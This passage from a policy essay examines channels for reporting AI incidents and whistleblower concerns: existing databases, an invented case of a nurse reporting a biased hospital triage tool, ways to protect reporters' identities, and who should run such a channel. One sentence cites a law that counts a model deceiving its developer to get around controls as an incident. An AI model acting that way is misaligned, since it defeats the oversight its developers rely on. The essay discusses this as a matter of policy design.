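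Like the health guidance, MITRE's AI incident sharing initiative protects organisations more than workers. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati says organisations can share incidents without worrying about their reputations. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, of which only three, not including MITRE's, let reporters stay anonymous. MITRE's form has 53 fields, the most in the comparison, and 15 are compulsory. It is also unclear how much people use the system. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists more than 20 new case studies and 45 new attack techniques in MITRE's wider AI security project, but gives no number of incident reports.

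The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, is one of the three that allow anonymity. A moderator could use it, but nobody has to respond to an entry. Longpre and colleagues built a form with six compulsory fields that can send one report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies at once. They designed it mainly for outside researchers, but a worker whose concern involves both a vendor and an employer has the same problem of not knowing where to report it.

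Several proposals would give governments a larger role. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports and creating a new agency to investigate incidents. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, by Gailmard, Spence and Ho, also proposes a government system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems in other fields accept anonymised or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) says organisations that use AI should create easy ways to report near misses and protected routes for escalating them.

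The largest gap is in the reporting of near misses, which usually outnumber accidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Wei and Heim also warn against using one system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible.

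### A nurse reports a triage tool

In this invented case, an emergency department uses an AI tool to rank arriving patients from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait). A nurse notices that it often gives a 4 to women over 60 whose heart attacks cause nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw but no chest pain. She has seen four cases in two months. Nurses caught three in time, but the fourth woman waited three hours and suffered lasting heart damage.

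Real tools make similar mistakes. *CODEX's AI and Diagnosis Webinar Series* (UCSF CODEX, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, recommended follow-up in 24 to 48 hours for more than half of true emergencies. Joyce and colleagues report that some hospital algorithms have underestimated the risk to non-white patients, leading to fewer alerts and later treatment for them.

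The nurse goes to a PSO that takes AI reports from her hospital. When the hospital joined, it accepted reply deadlines and agreed in writing that the PSO could tell regulators if the hospital missed them. The 2005 Act allows a PSO to disclose a report with the consent of the providers it identifies. Without such an agreement, the PSO might not be allowed to disclose that a hospital had ignored it.

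She fills in the form at home on her own phone. It asks for the tool and its version, the rankings the tool gave, what was actually wrong with the patients, and whether the problem is continuing. It does not ask for patients' names, because the hospital can find the records itself. She gives the PSO her name and number, which makes the report confidential rather than anonymous.

The next morning an analyst who used to be an emergency nurse calls her back. He asks whether staff entered the symptoms correctly, when the problem began and whom she has told. She says the rankings changed after a software update in March, so the vendor will know where to look, and that she complained to the nurse in charge of her shift two weeks ago. The analyst warns her that this nurse will probably suspect her, and she decides to go ahead. NASA returns a pilot's identifying details within days, but the PSO keeps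 hers until the case closes so it can ask her whether the fix worked. Until then, someone could leak them.

The analyst removes the nurse's name, the dates and the fact that she works nights. Only nine of the department's 80 nurses regularly work nights, so that detail would have made her much easier to identify. He keeps the software version and the patients' sex, age range and symptoms, because nobody could find the fault without them.

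He then grades the report. Duke's categories include harm, harm that staff mitigated, and near misses. This report includes serious harm, and the tool is still in use, so he puts it in the most urgent class. Suppose the department treats 100 such patients a year and the tool ranks 60 of them too low, or about five a month. If the PSO held the report for 30 days, as NASA does with railway reports, about five more women might wait too long, so it sends the report out that afternoon.

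| Recipient | What it gets | What it can do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's chief medical officer and AI lead | Patient group, symptoms, software version | Stop relying on low rankings for these patients; check past records | Temporary fix in 24 hours; full answer in 15 days |
| Vendor | The same, without the hospital's name | Test the model; warn other customers | 7 days |
| FDA, if the tool is a medical device | The same, plus the hospital's name if the hospital misses a deadline | Investigate the vendor | None that the PSO can set |

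Each recipient can do something the others cannot. The hospital can protect its own patients right away. The vendor can correct the model at every hospital that uses it. This matters far more if 200 similar hospitals use the model, because together they would rank about 33 of these patients too low every day. The FDA can put pressure on the vendor, but Joyce and colleagues point out that many AI tools in hospitals fall outside its authority. For those tools, the PSO would have to rely on the state agency that licenses the hospital.

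The hospital replies within a day that the tool only gives advice and that nurses are free to overrule it. The analyst rejects this plausible answer because people tend to trust advice that sounds confident, especially on a busy night, and one patient has already come to harm. He writes to the chief executive and the board's quality committee, saying he will tell the FDA or the state if they do not act within two days. Each step makes more people wonder who complained, so he tells the nurse before taking it. The PSO told her at the start that it would escalate a danger to life even if she changed her mind, but would never give her name. Some nurses will not report on those terms, but without them the PSO might know about a lethal fault and be unable to act.

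The board has a nurse check every low ranking for women over 60. The chief medical officer tells the department that this is part of a review of the March update, which gives staff a reason for the change other than a complaint. The vendor finds that the update gave too little weight to symptoms typed as free text, and corrects the model. The PSO warns its other member hospitals. On day 15, the nurse who made the report learns what the hospital has done, and a month later the analyst asks her whether the changes are working.

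Duke already does much of this internally, from intake to mitigation. The PSO can also keep the nurse's name from the hospital and reject the hospital's answer. But it can reject the answer only because the hospital signed the agreement, and a hospital that expected many such reports might refuse to sign.

### Counting suspects at a frontier developer

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's reporting system would suit AI. Developers compete fiercely, share little technical information, and have almost no unions to help run a scheme. AI's harms also spread across many industries. A more immediate problem for an individual employee is that few people could have written the report, which can make its author easy to identify.

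Suppose a company with 4,000 staff learns that someone has told an intermediary about a failed safety test. The numbers below are hypothetical, but a company could run this kind of search on its own records.

| What the company knows about the reporter | Staff who fit |
|---|---|
| Works at the company | 4,000 |
| Had access to the model's safety tests | 500 |
| Opened the failed test in the week before the report | 40 |
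| Had already objected to releasing the model | 5 |

Nobody has leaked a name, but the company is down to five people. It could question all of them, or punish all of them.

The intermediary can make the first clues less specific. If it mentions a failed test "this spring" instead of one last week, perhaps 200 people opened the results in that period and 25 of them had objected. If it says only that the company released a model that had failed one of the company's own tests, without naming the model, the number of objectors might rise to 100. A sensible rule would be to withhold any detail that leaves fewer than, say, 20 suspects. This makes the report vaguer, and the company may reply that it doesn't know which test the intermediary means.

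People who care enough to report a problem have usually complained about it internally first, so the most likely reporters are also the easiest to identify. The intermediary cannot hide those complaints, because the company already knows who objected. During the callback, an analyst should therefore ask the reporter whom she has told and how strongly she has argued.

The intermediary could also make an inquiry look routine by asking every developer the same questions each quarter, such as which models it released before finishing its tests. A question prompted by a report would then not stand out, much as garbling hides a real "yes" among false ones. But companies would have to answer many questions that no report had prompted, and a report might wait up to three months for the next round.

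A report is also less likely when there are few insiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as a simple, ready-to-use way to check whether countries are keeping agreements on AI. It rates their effectiveness as uncertain, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A company that restricts a project to ten trusted people therefore has fewer potential reporters and can more easily identify anyone who reports.

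### Monitored work devices

Blurring the identifying details in a report doesn't keep an employee anonymous if the company saw her write it. She should keep off work devices, as AIWI and Psst advise. She should also report from memory, because copying documents leaves a trail and gives the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

When a worker provides no documents, the intermediary has only her word. It can partly make up for this by asking where the evidence is, for example which internal database holds the test result and under what title. A regulator with the power to demand records could then ask for the right ones. An intermediary without that power would have to persuade the company to hand them over.

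Scheduled interviews, like those in the Fair Food Program's audits, would make contact with the intermediary less suspicious. Interviewing a random tenth of a 4,000-person company for half an hour each would take 200 hours a quarter. That is affordable, but the company would have to let the intermediary in. Someone with an urgent worry might also wait a long time to be selected.

### Trade secrets and dangerous detail

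The nurse could describe the triage tool's mistakes without knowing how it worked. An engineer may have to explain an unreleased design that a rival could use, or a method that a terrorist could use to get a model to help with a biological weapon.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes giving different recipients different information. Governments would get details of how companies train their models. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. The paper discusses reports from companies, but an intermediary could divide an employee's report in the same way. For example, a short summary would state that the company had released a model despite a dangerous test result, and a sealed technical annex that only a few vetted specialists could open would explain the result.

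In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest two ways for auditors to handle sensitive material. Only part of the audit team could see the most sensitive information, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or AI could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The first method needs the company's cooperation, so it would work only after the intermediary had raised the concern with the company. The second could help at intake if the employee ran the AI model on her own machine, but the summary might leave out important details.

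Splitting the report slows the process, because few people are both qualified to read the annex and free of ties to the company or its rivals. The collection of annexes would also attract thieves. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts on reporting attacks against AI agents. The experts raised data leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself as risks. An intermediary could reduce the danger by keeping annexes offline and destroying them when a case closes, as NASA destroys original reports, but it could not then re-examine an old case when a similar one arrived.

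None of this permits the employee to disclose the secret. Unless a law protects reports to the intermediary, she should give the annex only to a lawyer or a government recipient.

### Disagreement about what is unsafe

A nurse who reports that an AI tool missed a heart attack can point to the patient's diagnosis as evidence. But when an engineer reports that a model is too dangerous to release, she may be disagreeing with her managers about how much risk is acceptable, and an intermediary has no agreed standard for deciding who is right.

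Even the definition of an incident varies between laws. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Companies can exploit vague terms. Wei and Heim describe how American car manufacturers denied that certain defects concerned safety when the rules on which documents to hand over were unclear. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same defects.

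The most practical standard is the company's own promises. An intermediary can check whether the company skipped a test that its published safety framework required, released a model that had crossed one of the framework's limits, or made public claims that its internal results contradicted. These are questions of fact, and the company can hardly object to being held to its own promises. But a company can rewrite its framework to promise less, and an older framework may not mention a newly discovered danger.

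The intermediary therefore also needs an open category for concerns about conduct that breaks no promise, and a small panel of experts to judge which concerns deserve an answer. The panel will sometimes be wrong, and companies will accuse it of substituting its opinion for theirs. It could avoid some of this criticism by passing on the facts and asking the company to explain its decision, without declaring the model unsafe. If the managers already know about the concern and disagree, as they did before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the question has to go to someone who can overrule them, such as the board.

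### Warnings that cannot wait

Most ways to protect a reporter take time. The intermediary can wait for a second account, as an information escrow does, hold a report until its date is less likely to identify the reporter, or include it in a quarterly round of questions. None of these works for an engineer who learns on Friday that the company will release a dangerous model on Monday, or that an AI agent is already inside someone else's computers.

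Reports of unsafe AI deployments need a separate emergency line. An analyst on duty would take the call, ask a few questions and contact a named safety officer at the company and a public authority within hours. The analyst should tell both at once, because the company can stop the model fastest and the authority can check that it did. SB 53 already requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about certain incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so some of the necessary contacts should exist.

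Acting quickly on a report makes the reporter easier to identify. In the hypothetical company, the intermediary would have to give the current date and name the model, which would leave about five suspects. The analyst should tell the reporter this and let her decide whether to go ahead, unless lives are at risk and the intermediary has said in advance that it will act anyway. She may need a lawyer more than anonymity. A 24-hour line also takes at least five people to staff, since a week has 168 hours. They would need enough expertise to recognise mistaken reports, because a few false alarms could lead companies to ignore the next report.

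A quick warning can also save evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this period may run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly. An intermediary could ask the company on the first day to preserve its logs, even if the investigation takes much longer.

### Who should run the channel

A government research body, an independent non-profit or a contracted vendor could run such a channel. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. The list also works well for private hosts, but none of the three possible hosts has all four qualities.

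| | Government research body | Independent non-profit | Contracted vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Public budget, which politicians can cut | Donations and grants | Fees, usually from the company concerned |
| Expertise | Can employ specialists and test models | Can recruit outside experts for each case | Good at taking reports; would have to hire AI specialists |
| Power to compel a response | None unless a law grants it; can alert a regulator | None; can publish | Whatever the contract allows |
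| Main weakness | Some staff distrust the government | May run out of money | The company can end the contract |

A research body comes closest to NASA's role in aviation. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models but does not regulate the companies that make them. Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid collecting reports that could make them look bad. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation, which separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators. It warns that without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

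A non-profit intermediary would suit people who distrust the government, and AIWI and Psst already offer some of the necessary services. But companies can ignore a non-profit. It could threaten to publish a report, but publication might identify the reporter or reveal a dangerous secret, so it could rarely carry out the threat in the most important cases.

A vendor could start soonest, since companies already use vendors for their hotlines. Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards for AI auditors that would also help with vendors, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from choosing a firm for its leniency, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. The Millstone nuclear plant shows that an overseer paid by the company can be independent if a regulator controls the terms. A vendor is the weakest of the three options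 without that regulator.

Any host will have trouble funding the channel. Suppose it receives 200 reports a year and needs eight specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads. Each report would then cost $12,000, which is 16 times NASA's estimate for railway reports. AI companies would still pay many of those specialists more.

For frontier developers, a government research body seems the best choice if a law protects people who report to it, keeps the reports out of lawsuits and public records requests, and requires companies to answer its questions by a deadline. It should not have the power to order a fix, because that would make it a regulator and companies and staff would start to treat it as one. If a company refused to answer, or gave an answer the experts rejected, the body could pass the de-identified facts to a regulator that can act. Staff who distrust the government could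 report through a lawyer, who would not pass on their names.

Hospitals can use existing patient safety organizations (PSOs), which already have legal protection and clinical staff, without waiting for a new body. A hospital could add reply deadlines and consent to escalation to its next PSO contract.
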